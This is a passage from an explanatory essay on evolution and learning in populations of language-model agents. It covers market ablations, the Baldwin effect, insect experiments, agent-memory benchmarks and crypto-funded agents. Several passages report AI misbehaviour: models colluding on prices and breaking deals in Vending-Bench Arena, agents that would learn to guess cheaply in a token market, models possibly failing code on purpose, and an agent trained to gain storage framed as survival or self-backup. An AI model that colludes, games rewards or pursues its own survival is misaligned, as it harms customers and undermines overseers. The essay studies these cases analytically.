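| Without mutation of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without amendment of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, which is less than one test question. Removing amendment lowered it by 26.5 points. Without amendment, the market still had auctions, payments, bankruptcy and copies of the richest agents, but on average its score fell during training, ending far below the initial 45.0%.

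In mathematics, the researchers changed the prices but kept every part of the system. Multiplying the rent by ten, quadrupling the rewards or cutting them to a fifth lowered the average by only two to five points. The results evidently did not depend on finely tuned prices, which is reassuring for anyone building such a market. But large changes in economic pressure also mattered much less than removing amendment did in finance.

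The obvious explanation is that the amending model diagnoses failures. The paper doesn't print that model's instruction or list its inputs, but several passages imply that it receives more than the old prompt. Qi and colleagues describe amended agents as having "awareness of past failures". In the cloud task, an evaluator had used its limited tests on programs that were no better than before. Its replacement was prompted to run quick checks first and request a test only if they suggested a real chance of improvement. When a later edit removed required parts of the program, the next version of the prompt added a check for those parts.

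That advice could not have come from an empty account. Some mutations of successful agents were also based on the agents' records. For example, one new instruction for the agent that edited the code came from good behaviour in its recent reasoning. This is close to GEPA, which improved prompts by having a model read what went wrong.

The science prompts suggest the same division of work. Choosing a parent from 14 agents five times conveys at most about 19 bits of information, far too little to account for the detailed instructions the lineage gained. The market may still have steered the model toward the agents most worth revising.

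Amendment might also have helped just by preserving tools. Each finance agent has only one tool. If the agent that searches filings goes bankrupt, an amended replacement can still search filings, but a copy of the richest agent may have a different tool. Without amendment, the population could lose tools it needs, which would lower its score even if the diagnoses were useless.

Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. One would keep the amendments but choose at random which agents to remove and copy, as in the neutral control of Pilgrim and colleagues. The other would keep the bankruptcies but have the model reword each failed prompt without seeing what had gone wrong. If the first version did nearly as well as the full market and the second did badly, the diagnoses would account for most of the improvement. The published results suggest this but don't establish it.

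### How much of the coordination emerged

Qi and colleagues conclude that simple economic incentives are enough for agents to organise and improve themselves, and that designing incentives can be an alternative to designing agents. They say no central controller plans the work or labels each agent's performance. Nobody did specify the full sequence of turns, and the agents found many different ones. In the cloud task, a simple improvement took four turns, while a difficult search took 22.

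The researchers still provided a lot of structure. They chose the founding roles, such as planner and verifier, and decided which tools each agent could use. In the science task, agents with the same role could not act twice in a row, and only certain agents could finish the job. The reward also came from outside the market and depended on correct answers or a simulator's score. This is very different from a market in which agents must judge their own answers or persuade a customer who cannot check them.

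The evidence that teams became more efficient is also thin. Qi and colleagues emphasise that one early success in science took ten turns and a later one took three, and suggest that the executor had learned to do the verifier's checks itself. But the first success also took three turns, and another late success took ten. Across the ten successes they list, the first five averaged 5.0 turns and the last five 4.8.

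The researchers also tested whether an agent with all four finance tools would take over. It multiplied briefly but soon fell back to a single agent, while the specialists in filings and web searches grew to between five and eight agents. The researchers think specialists benefit more from amendment because each correction addresses the same kind of mistake. The generalist's prompt instead filled up with broad advice to be careful.

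That seems reasonable, but the newcomer rule may have contributed. Every new specialist could outbid the generalist the first time they competed, whether or not the specialist was better. Adding the generalist after the specialists, so that it entered with the highest bid, would better test whether the generalist is really weaker.

The amount of computation required is a practical problem for any version of this system. A market of 14 agents needs 140 yes-or-no decisions from the language model to complete ten turns, in addition to the work itself. According to John, the societies tested so far had 10 to 17 agents, and the researchers plan to compare larger groups against a stronger model and against a single model that gets more computation, all on equal budgets. Until they do, it is unknown whether a single agent with the same budget could match the market.

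Only the prompts adapt, which is the main limitation Qi and colleagues acknowledge. Because the model is frozen, the system may struggle on tasks that need new skills, so they suggest training the model's parameters as well. Each agent keeps the same prompt until it goes bankrupt, so any lasting improvement in the agents has to come from replacing some or adding new ones.

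## When selection favours agents that can learn

The market in Economy of Minds could only select among fixed prompts. Selection can also favour an ability to learn, provided that agents differ in this ability and pass it on. Suppose one agent's prompt tells it to record why a client rejected its work and to read those notes before each new job. If this makes the agent more profitable, it will leave more copies, and the instruction will spread. The agent learns nothing about its clients when other agents go bankrupt, but those bankruptcies make room for more agents that keep notes.

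This process has an outer loop, in which selection changes which agents exist, and an inner loop, in which a single agent changes its behaviour during its life because of its own experience. If every agent had the same memory program and the same instructions for using it, selection would have no better learners to favour.

### A search that evolution cannot manage alone

Learning can influence evolution even though what animals learn does not change the genes they pass on. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued this in 1896, and biologists now call it the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated the effect with a simulation designed to be extremely difficult for evolution alone.

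Each simulated organism has a brain with 20 possible connections. Only one of about a million combinations gives any advantage, just as the 20-instruction prompt earned nothing until every setting was right. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. One form fixes the right setting, another fixes the wrong one, and the third, written "?", leaves the organism to learn the setting.

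The organism learns only by random guessing. On every trial, it picks random settings for its "?" connections, and it stops if it finds the right combination. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, reports 1,000 organisms per generation with 1,000 trials each. Organisms that succeed earlier are more likely to become parents, and their offspring inherit their genes but not the settings they learned.

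A single wrong gene makes success impossible. For an organism with no wrong genes, everything depends on how much it has to guess:

| Number of "?" genes | Average trials needed | Chance of success within 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Right from birth |
| 5 | 32 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 20 | About 1 million | 0.1% |

Learning therefore gives partial solutions value. An organism with ten right genes and ten "?" genes will probably succeed, and one with fifteen right genes will succeed much sooner and have more offspring. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack when somebody tells you you are getting close.

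At the start, each gene has a 50% chance of being "?" and a 25% chance of each fixed form. On average, only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong gene, but the chance that at least one organism finds the combination is already 43%. Without learning, trying 1,000 random combinations per generation would take about 1,000 generations to produce the first success. Sexual reproduction would then probably break up the winning combination. Hinton and Nowlan's search without learning never solved the problem. With learning, according to Houghton, the wrong genes disappeared within about 20 generations.

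Twenty generations contain only 20,000 organisms, but those organisms could make up to 20 million guesses, far more than the number of combinations. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a learning trial can be almost as useful to the search as a whole new organism, while using far fewer resources. The advantage comes from this difference, which would not hold in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, where an agent lost 400 units for each wrong answer.

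### Doubts about the Baldwin effect

The "?" genes never disappear from the simulation, and Houghton reports that they still make up about 45% of genes after the population settles. Hinton and Nowlan explain that organisms can learn the last few settings in a few trials, so there is little selection pressure to set them genetically. But 45% of 20 genes is nine, and an organism with nine "?" genes needs 512 trials on average, which is half its life. The rest of the "?" genes probably persist by accident, because an early success spreads its "?" genes through the population, and breeding that only recombines existing genes cannot bring back a form of a gene that has died out.

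Learning can also slow evolution by hiding genetic differences. An organism with two "?" genes needs only about four trials, so it does almost as well as one born with the answer. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, reports that an experiment on fruit flies gave the first direct evidence that learning speeds up genetic change in some circumstances and slows it in others.

Hinton and Nowlan accept that their example is extreme. If small improvements already increase fitness, as with the evolvable rules that Valiant studied, evolution depends less on learning. The biologist George Gaylord Simpson, who named the Baldwin effect in 1953, thought the idea was consistent but doubted that the effect occurred often.

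The simulated organisms also recognise the right combination when they find it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that learning can't help until organisms have this ability. An agent that never finds out whether its answers were right has no reason to stop guessing, however many attempts it gets.

Researchers also disagree about what happens after learning has spread. The editorial *Evolution, Learning, and Instinct* describes a second step, in which evolution may replace a learned behaviour with a fixed one because learning takes time and energy and sometimes involves dangerous mistakes. The biologist Ernst Mayr objected that this assumes rigid behaviour is better than flexible behaviour. Whether it is better depends on how much time, energy and risk learning involves and how often the right behaviour changes.

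### Inheriting a standard of success

Hinton and Nowlan gave their organisms a test of success, but Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with only natural selection as feedback. Their agents lived in a grid world with plants to eat, trees to hide in and carnivores to avoid. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The action network chose where to move and could change during the agent's life, while the evaluation network scored the agent's current situation and stayed fixed.

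The agent learned from changes in that score:

reward = score now − score one step earlier

If moving towards a plant raised the score from an agent's evaluation network, the agent became more likely to repeat the move, even though nobody had specified that plants were good. An agent whose network gave high scores to carnivores would learn to approach them and probably die young. Selection could therefore shape what agents found rewarding, while each agent learned how to obtain it.

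Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone. They published no significance tests and few of their settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each design. A trial ended when the whole population had died or after 2,000 steps:

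| Type of agent | Average survival of the population | Populations still alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 steps | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps | 8.7% |
| Fixed network, with neither | 905 steps | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 steps | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 steps | 2.3% |

Evolution and learning together again did best, but adding evolution to learning gained only 61 steps. Evolution without learning did worse than random movement. The trials may have been too short for selection to build useful behaviour, since half of the evolution-only populations were dead by step 748, but that would not explain why evolution made things worse. It is also unclear why learning alone worked so well, because selection could not improve the evaluation networks that guided learning unless they were inherited.

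Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. With learning alone, agents using these rules survived for 1,149 steps, longer than the neural agents that had both learning and evolution. Here, the designers' choice of how agents represent their behaviour mattered more than adding selection.

Ackley and Littman followed one successful population for much longer and saw the Baldwin effect. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe how agents first learned to approach plants, and their descendants later did so from birth. Ackley and Littman also saw "shielding" in the long run, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from selection. An agent that avoids carnivores by instinct can carry an evaluation network that favours them, because the fault rarely has time to do damage. A lineage can therefore look well adapted while the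 goals that guide its learning get worse.

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) describes a later simulation in which each creature inherits a set of rewards and an expectation of how much it will receive from each. When it becomes a parent, it updates both from its own experience and passes them on. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its original rewards had encouraged. This shows that a population can correct its own goals without a designer stepping in, but not that selection alone could do it, since the parents' experience also changed the rewards they passed on.

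### When learning is worth its cost

A fixed habit is cheap and works from the first day, so learning has to earn more than the habit would. Suppose an agent spends its life reading invoices from one supplier, and 70% of suppliers write the day before the month. An agent that always assumes this order is right 70% of the time on average. A learner gets half of its first ten invoices right while it works out the supplier's habit, and 95% from then on. After n invoices, the expected numbers of correct readings are

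fixed agent: 0.7n

learner: 5 + 0.95(n − 10) = 0.95n − 4.5

The learner is ahead only after 18 invoices. If keeping and reading notes costs a tenth of the value of a correct reading on each invoice, it needs 30 invoices to get ahead. If 95% of suppliers wrote the day first, it would never catch up. And if the supplier switched the date order at random from one invoice to the next, the notes would be useless.

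Selection therefore favours learning when the right behaviour differs from one life to the next but stays predictable within a life, and when lives last long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh its disadvantages. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus among theorists that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial. They add that this idea has been hard to test directly, partly because researchers comparing species must guess at the conditions in which each evolved.

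Breeding experiments avoid this problem by controlling those conditions. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for 51 generations under conditions designed to reward learning. The flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical. Several hours later, the researchers offered both jellies without quinine and favoured flies that still avoided the one that had been bitter. Within 20 generations, the selected flies were markedly better at this.

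*Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes an experiment on parasitic wasps that included the equivalent of a neutral control. Females laid eggs against a yellow or blue background, and a day later they chose between the colours. In four selected lines, only females that chose their training colour founded the next generation. In four control lines, the experimenters picked the founders at random. After ten generations, learning had improved significantly in all four selected lines, while the control lines showed no consistent change. This is good evidence that selection improved learning, since both sets of wasps went through the same training.

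The theory considers the kind of change as well as its timescale. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) examined how different kinds of change affect both learned and inborn choices. For *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014), they bred fruit flies for dozens of generations with a bad taste linked to a colour or an odour. The resulting lines were ready to learn from different experiences. According to the review *Origins of Knowledge*, the results support the view that how reliable such links were in a species' past shapes what it learns. Selection can thus favour learning from one kind of evidence without making an animal a better learner in general.

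Better learning also had drawbacks. The New York Times (2008) reported a test of young flies in which about half of the fast learners survived, compared with 80% of ordinary flies. The fast learners' lives were also about 15% shorter. Conversely, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well than others early in life, although the difference disappeared with age.

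### What this implies for a market of agents

The simulations and insect experiments support these conditions in general. Applying them to language-model agents is an inference, because none of these experiments involved such agents or a market.

The agents in the arithmetic market could not learn, and a good fixed prompt was all they needed because the problem always had the same form. Learners would have a better chance in a market where each agent served new clients with different habits and kept each client for a long time.

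Fines can remove learners before they have learned. Suppose agents with a memory enter the accuracy market with 1,000 units each and get half of their first ten answers right while they learn. Only about a quarter would last through those ten rounds, compared with about 98% if they started with 3,000 units. An operator who wants agents to learn should therefore give newcomers more money or a period without fines, even though this also keeps bad agents in the market longer.

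An agent can pass on what it has learned more easily than a fly can, because its notes are text that an operator can copy. Hinton and Nowlan note that an animal would have to work out which genetic changes would reproduce what it had learned, which is extremely hard. In the invoice example, a learner that lasts for 12 invoices gets about 6.9 right, fewer than the fixed agent's 8.4. If it then passes its notes to a copy that serves the same supplier for another 12, the two learners get 18.3 right in total, compared with 16.8 for two fixed agents. Copying notes can therefore give learners an advantage even when their lives are short, but it does harm if the copy moves to a supplier with a different habit and trusts the old notes.

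When some agents learn, they can remove the advantage of learning for the rest. If translation pays better than editing, agents that notice will switch to translation until the two pay the same, and agents that never learned to switch will then earn just as much. Biologists study a similar problem in the producer–scrounger game, where some animals find food and others take it from them. Katsnelson, Motro and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of learned strategy choice in a frequency-dependent game*, cite an earlier analysis in which learning by some individuals stopped learning from evolving in the rest. When Katsnelson and colleagues modelled the learning process explicitly, learning spread easily through the whole population. Which result applies to an agent market probably depends on how quickly pay changes and how much switching costs.

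Working in teams could have the same effect that learning had in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. Houghton removed learning and put organisms in groups of four, which succeeded if, for each of the 20 positions, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of right genes per organism rose quickly to 16, then slowly towards 20. At 16, a group succeeds 97% of the time, so selection for the remaining right genes is weak. Agents that always work in teams might keep partial skills long enough to combine them, but never become able to do the job alone.

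An operator could test whether a market had favoured learners by giving its final agents an unfamiliar kind of job and tracking their results over fifty attempts. If selection had favoured learning, these agents would improve faster than their founders and faster than agents from a neutral control. Agents with a good fixed routine might start well but would not improve, and a good learner might start no better than the others, so the first score alone would show very little.

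## Whether persistent agents learn from their own experience

A persistent agent can learn only if its experience changes something that affects its later work, so surviving a thousand jobs does not show that it has learned. An agent in the arithmetic market could have answered a thousand questions without improving, because nothing it did on one question affected how it answered the next.

### What can change during an agent's life

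*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes the possibilities in one equation:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s for everything the agent keeps outside them, and e for its experience. The update procedure U turns the old θ and s into new ones, but if the model is frozen, only s can change.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent discovers that one client pays its bills from two bank accounts. The discovery could end up in any of four places:

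| Place | What it holds | When it affects the work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The text of the session so far | At every request, until the session ends or the program trims the text | The discovery drops out when space runs short |
| Stored notes | "This client has two accounts" | When a search finds the note | The search misses it, or the client closes an account and the note becomes false |
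| Self-written instructions or code | "Check for a second account", or a script that does so | At every request, or whenever the agent runs the script | The agent applies the rule to clients it does not fit |
| Model parameters | Many small numerical changes | At every token the model writes | Training damages older abilities, and nobody can simply delete the mistake |

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes factual memory from experiential memory, which comes from the agent's own interactions. The record that the client has two accounts is factual memory. A lesson such as "look for a second account before reporting a missing payment" is experiential, and could help with new clients. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent keeps such lessons as a library of skills. It retrieves a skill, uses it on a task and revises the library based on the result. The bidders in *Evolving Deception*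 that rewrote their own prompts also changed their instructions without changing the model.

### Remembering and improving

According to *MemoryBench* (2025), most memory tests feed a system a long history and then ask questions about it. These tests measure recall, but an agent can remember every complaint it has received and still repeat its mistakes.

A more informative test is to run the same system with and without its memory, as Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) did in *Continual Learning Bench*. Their benchmark covers six kinds of work, including sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these queries that it doesn't use. An agent that works out what the names mean should need fewer queries later. Halfway through,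 the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The researchers measure learning as the share of the possible improvement that memory achieves:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent saves 20% of its queries without memory and 40% with it, its gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. This measure doesn't count any skill with databases that the model already had.

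The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, gained 25.4%. Nearly all of that gain came from three of the six kinds of work. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, gained 19.5% with the same set-up, so it was no better at learning on the job. Agents also tended to keep mistaken early beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems, but this is too broad. Sonnet 4.6 did gain less when it had to keep a notepad (18.2%) than when it kept its history. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and only 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much. But it gained 20.2% with Mem0, another memory system. The sequences were also only tens of problems long, whereas an agent that works for months will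 eventually have more history than fits in its context.

On the first problem after each change of conditions, an agent has to rely on what it learned before the change. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on these problems, so most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most learning, although it adapted less well to new information.

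### When a better model looks like a better learner

Scores from longer and more realistic tests are harder to interpret. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 professional tasks. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, an agent reviews bug fixes for a company's computer chip, then uses its findings to test the chip and write warnings for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels when it could revise each failed submission once.

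This figure combines learning with the ability the model had at the start. The exam's developers acknowledge that isolating the effect of knowledge kept between tasks would require another comparison, with the agent's memory reset before every task. They found that feedback and a second attempt raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but some of that gain could come from the second attempt alone.

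Opus 5 passed the first level of 86% of tasks but completed all five levels of only 23%. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would complete about 24% of tasks, so the low completion rate does not show that Opus 5 failed to learn. Counting only the tasks in which it reached each level, its pass rates were 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. These rates have no clear trend, and even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because later levels have more requirements but the tasks that remain tend to be easier.

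Vending-Bench 2, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, puts an agent under economic pressure for much longer. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, managing stock, prices and suppliers, and the headline score is the average of five runs. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments, according to an unofficial summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. The program trims the context at about 69,000 tokens, so the agent needs notes and reminders to keep track of anything from months earlier.

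An agent's balance can grow without any learning, because a business with more cash can buy more stock, and sales vary with the season and the weather. A newer model may also score higher because it made better decisions from the first day. An operator could test for learning by erasing the agent's lessons halfway through the year while leaving its cash, stock and order records alone. If the agent then earned less than in an undisturbed run, the lessons had been helping it earn more.

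Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version of Vending-Bench in which several models run machines in the same market. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) described a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices after learning that they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

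The models probably got the idea of fixing prices from training, since they turned to it once they knew they would be competitors. A final balance in this version also depends on the rivals, so it is even weaker evidence of what an agent learned during the year.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether agents can learn from the feedback that ordinary work produces. All three work for The Memory Company, whose memory system they tested. Their agents handled each of 97 requests from simulated bank customers four times, and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents.

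One agent kept no memory. A second was told after each conversation whether the outcome was correct, then wrote itself a rule. A third also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed. With the model Mistral Large, the second agent's success rate was 1.6 times that of the agent without memory, and the third's was 2.6 times. The third agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. With Claude Sonnet 5, receiving the correct actions after failures raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

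A right-or-wrong verdict can convey no more information than survival or bankruptcy can, but it was more useful here because the agent had the full conversation, knew the verdict applied to it, and could try again.

The main weakness is that the agents faced the same 97 tasks in every round. Agents with and without memory did about equally well in the first round, and a gap appeared when the tasks were repeated. An agent that has been corrected has in effect seen the answer, so its next success may show only that it remembered. New requests that depended on the same bank rules would be a better test of learning.

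Tablan and colleagues also let each model read the notes that the other had written with the help of corrections. Sonnet 5's notes raised Mistral's success rate by 22.4 percentage points, and Mistral's notes raised Sonnet's by 6.6. One agent's notes can therefore help an agent built on a different model, although both agents had the same tasks in this experiment.

### How notes go bad

*From Storage to Experience* (2026) treats drawing general lessons from scattered experience as the most advanced stage in the development of agent memory. Current models do not do this very reliably. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly condense records of past work into lessons. On a simulated shopping task, an agent scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples but only 0.20 with lessons from 128, no better than with no memory.

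In another experiment, the researchers chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 53% of them. Some decline was likely, since a few of the original successes may have been lucky. But when each update drew on all the puzzles at once, the model still solved every one after 50 rounds. The decline therefore came from rewriting the lessons one puzzle at a time.

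Zhang and colleagues identify three causes, which the bookkeeping agent could easily run into:

- **Wrong grouping.** The agent combines a missing payment with a late payment and writes one rule for both.
- **Lost conditions.** "This client pays from two accounts" becomes "clients pay from two accounts".
- **Narrow experience.** After fifty invoices from one client, the agent treats that client's habits as general accounting practice.

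Stronger models do not avoid the problem. When coding agents had full control over their own memory, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Zhang and colleagues say all four models they tested ended at or below their original level, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended at 48%, eight points above its starting score. Measuring the fall from each model's best score also makes it look larger, because the peak may be partly luck.

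Keeping the original records helped. Agents that could choose what to store mostly kept raw examples, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise everything. Agents cannot keep all their raw records indefinitely, because the records keep growing. Ding and colleagues, who surveyed several such studies, attribute the harm to the build-up of rewritten memory rather than to any single bad entry.

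### Survival is the Only Reward

Training the parameters avoids the need to search for notes, but the system still needs a way to choose which experience to train on. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, based that choice on a physical resource, storage space. They placed a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, in a network of simulated Linux computers and told it to free up space. They connect storage with survival because an agent could use it to back up itself or its training data. They say money could play the same role but would have complicated the experiment.

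The process works as follows:

1. The model explores the system by writing and running code.
2. It lists strategies for gaining space and writes code to carry one out. If the code fails, it has up to three attempts to correct it.
3. The program measures the change in usable space.
4. Only runs that gained space count as successful and stay in the training data.
5. After about 4,500 records, the researchers fine-tune the original model on the data, along with 500 older programming examples to limit forgetting. The new version then starts exploring.

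The researchers ran three lineages through this process and gave each a name. All three used the same procedure up to version 5, training on all the data so far. From version 6, Terese continued to use everything, Miri used only the three most recent datasets, and Katalin used three of the best earlier ones. The table gives the share of storage that each version gained on newly generated systems, averaged over three tests of 100 attempts:

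| Version | Terese | Miri | Katalin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 6.2% | 8.9% |
| 11 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| 13 | 16.6% | 9.0% | 5.7% |

Dodgson and colleagues regard Miri as the breakthrough because it improved without a growing training set. They say this shows the system can support indefinite improvement. But Miri had already reached 8.7% by version 8, so it improved only slightly on these tests afterward.

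The paper attributes Katalin's collapse to training on peak performances from different periods, which taught the model incompatible strategies. Versions 12 and 13 used the same three datasets and did equally badly, which suggests that the data was at fault rather than one unlucky training run. The repeated datasets also point to a problem with training only on a lineage's best past results. After a collapse, the lineage may keep training on the same data because its new results are too poor to replace the old ones.

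The comparison is weak, though, because each rule had only one lineage. Terese was already gaining twice as much space as Miri at version 5, before the rules differed, so luck in the early rounds evidently had a large effect.

Most surprisingly, the share of Terese's code that worked on the first attempt fell from 18% to zero between versions 1 and 13, even though the share that ran rose from 26% to 88%. Dodgson and colleagues think the models learned to fail deliberately in order to get informative error messages. A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned from the training data to write code that needed correcting. Every step in a successful run received the same credit, including failed first attempts, and a run with corrections produced more records than one that worked immediately. Removing the failed attempts from the data and training again would help to decide between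 the two explanations.

The title also overstates what the experiment showed. A model that freed little space did not disappear, and the researchers still trained a successor from the original model. Selection applied to the records of behaviour. The instruction to free up space and the rule for keeping data worked much like an ordinary goal and reward.

Even so, some of what the trained models learned carried over to Windows-based systems, which they had not trained on. The original model gained 3.6% of the space there, and the last version of Terese gained 15.7%. Version 2 had already reached 13.7%, so eleven more rounds added only two points. Part of the early improvement was probably elicitation, because the share of code that ran jumped from 26% to 70% after one round of training. The experiment had no neutral control, such as a model trained on randomly chosen runs, so it can't show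 how much selecting successful runs contributed.

### Whether stored text counts as learning

Dodgson and colleagues argue that if the parameters are frozen, performance depends only on the starting parameters and gets worse as the environment changes. *Continual Learning Exam* instead counts changes to stored knowledge as learning, and *Memento-Skills* is built on the same view. Its reasoning is that a model's behaviour depends on what it reads as well as on its parameters:

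π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here π is the chance that the agent takes action a in situation s with memory M, μ is the chance that it retrieves note c, and p is the frozen model's chance of taking that action after reading the note. The sum runs over all the notes.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent checks for a second account 10% of the time without the relevant note and 90% of the time with it. If its search finds the note 80% of the time, it will check in 74% of cases (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%), up from 10%, without any change to the model.

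Dodgson and colleagues are right about an agent that sees only the current situation. If the agent can also read its notes, they are right only if the notes count as part of the environment, like a manual on a desk. The disagreement is then mostly about whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model with its files. The second meaning is more useful in a market, because customers pay for the work of the whole system.

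Stored text can pass all three tests for learning. In *Continual Learning Bench*, removing the memory showed that experience had caused the gains. The memory also lasted from one problem to the next and helped with questions the agent had not seen. The banking experiment passes the first two tests, but because its tasks repeat, it is unclear whether it passes the third.

Notes can supply facts that the model never saw in training, such as a client's bank details, but they do not make the model better at reading them. Training can improve that skill but risks damaging others. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the last versions of all three of Dodgson's lineages scored two to four percentage points below the original model.

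### Why a long life is not enough

An agent also needs feedback that it can connect to particular decisions. Suppose a vending machine's weekly takings have a standard deviation of about $40, and a new price for crisps adds $10 a week. To detect the difference at two standard errors, the agent would need about 128 weeks at each price, far longer than the simulated year in Vending-Bench 2. If it can see the takings from crisps alone, and these have a standard deviation of only $8, it needs about five weeks at each price.

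Better records help an agent only if it can act on them. If the program trims the agent's context and the agent keeps no notes, it may raise the price of crisps every spring and lose the same customers each time.

Economic pressure can also make careful learning harder. An agent that is almost out of money cannot afford five weeks at what may be the wrong price, so it may change the price, the supplier and the stock all at once. If revenue then rises, the agent can't tell which change to repeat.

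Even with clear feedback and a good memory, an agent will learn whatever the market rewards. In the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, agents paid for every token but faced no penalty for wrong answers. An agent that kept notes on its earnings would soon have learned, perhaps within a few rounds, that guessing was cheaper than working out the answer, and no agent would have had to go bankrupt first.

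## Agents that must earn their keep outside the laboratory

Since late 2024, several companies have released agents with limited budgets into public worlds, and in two of these projects the agents need money from real people. None of the projects has the controls that Pilgrim and colleagues used in the arithmetic market, but they show whether Lewontin's conditions (agents that differ, copies that resemble their parents, and differences in survival or reproduction) hold in practice, and whether there is evidence of learning.

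### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched in December 2024, comes closest to the textbook scheme. Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months in *Spore in the Wild*. They analysed 17,214 posts by the founding agent on the social network X, traced the agents' transactions and interviewed the developers.

Each agent issues its own memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on attention, and promotes it on X. The proceeds pay for the agent's computing. If the coins reach a total value of $500,000, the agent may reproduce by copying its genome, a file of settings such as how often it posts, with random changes. An agent that doesn't reach the target within a set time, such as 14 days, destroys itself, and any remaining money goes into a common fund.

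On paper, this satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions. In practice, the family died out except for its founder:

| Generation | Agents | Average number of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

By 18 May 2025, the founder's coins were worth a total of $1.1 million and its wallet held about $114,000, but all 13 descendants were gone. Any useful changes in their genomes were lost with them, so none accumulated. Enthusiasm for memecoins also faded during this period, so the falling birth rate does not show that the descendants were worse than their ancestors.

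The bigger problem is that an agent's success had little to do with its behavior. Speculators put a lot of money into the coins of the first two children, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as the coins existed, before anyone could have judged either agent. In the Price equation, selection changes a trait only if the trait covaries with fitness. If buyers pay for a famous parent or a fashionable market, the covariance between behavior and fitness is close to zero apart from luck, and many more generations would not have helped.

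Hu and Rong also describe an arms race with "snipers", traders and bots that bought up a new coin the moment it appeared and left ordinary buyers with nothing. The first launches failed because of snipers. In the next generation, the parent spread its money over seven candidate coins and chose the one that snipers had affected least. In the generation after that, it launched candidates at random times, abandoned any with suspicious early buying, and announced a coin's address only when its buyers looked genuine.

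Hu and Rong call this an evolutionary adaptation, which is misleading because the developers wrote both defences. They learned from the snipers and changed the code accordingly. An outsider who saw only that later generations were harder to attack could easily have credited natural selection.

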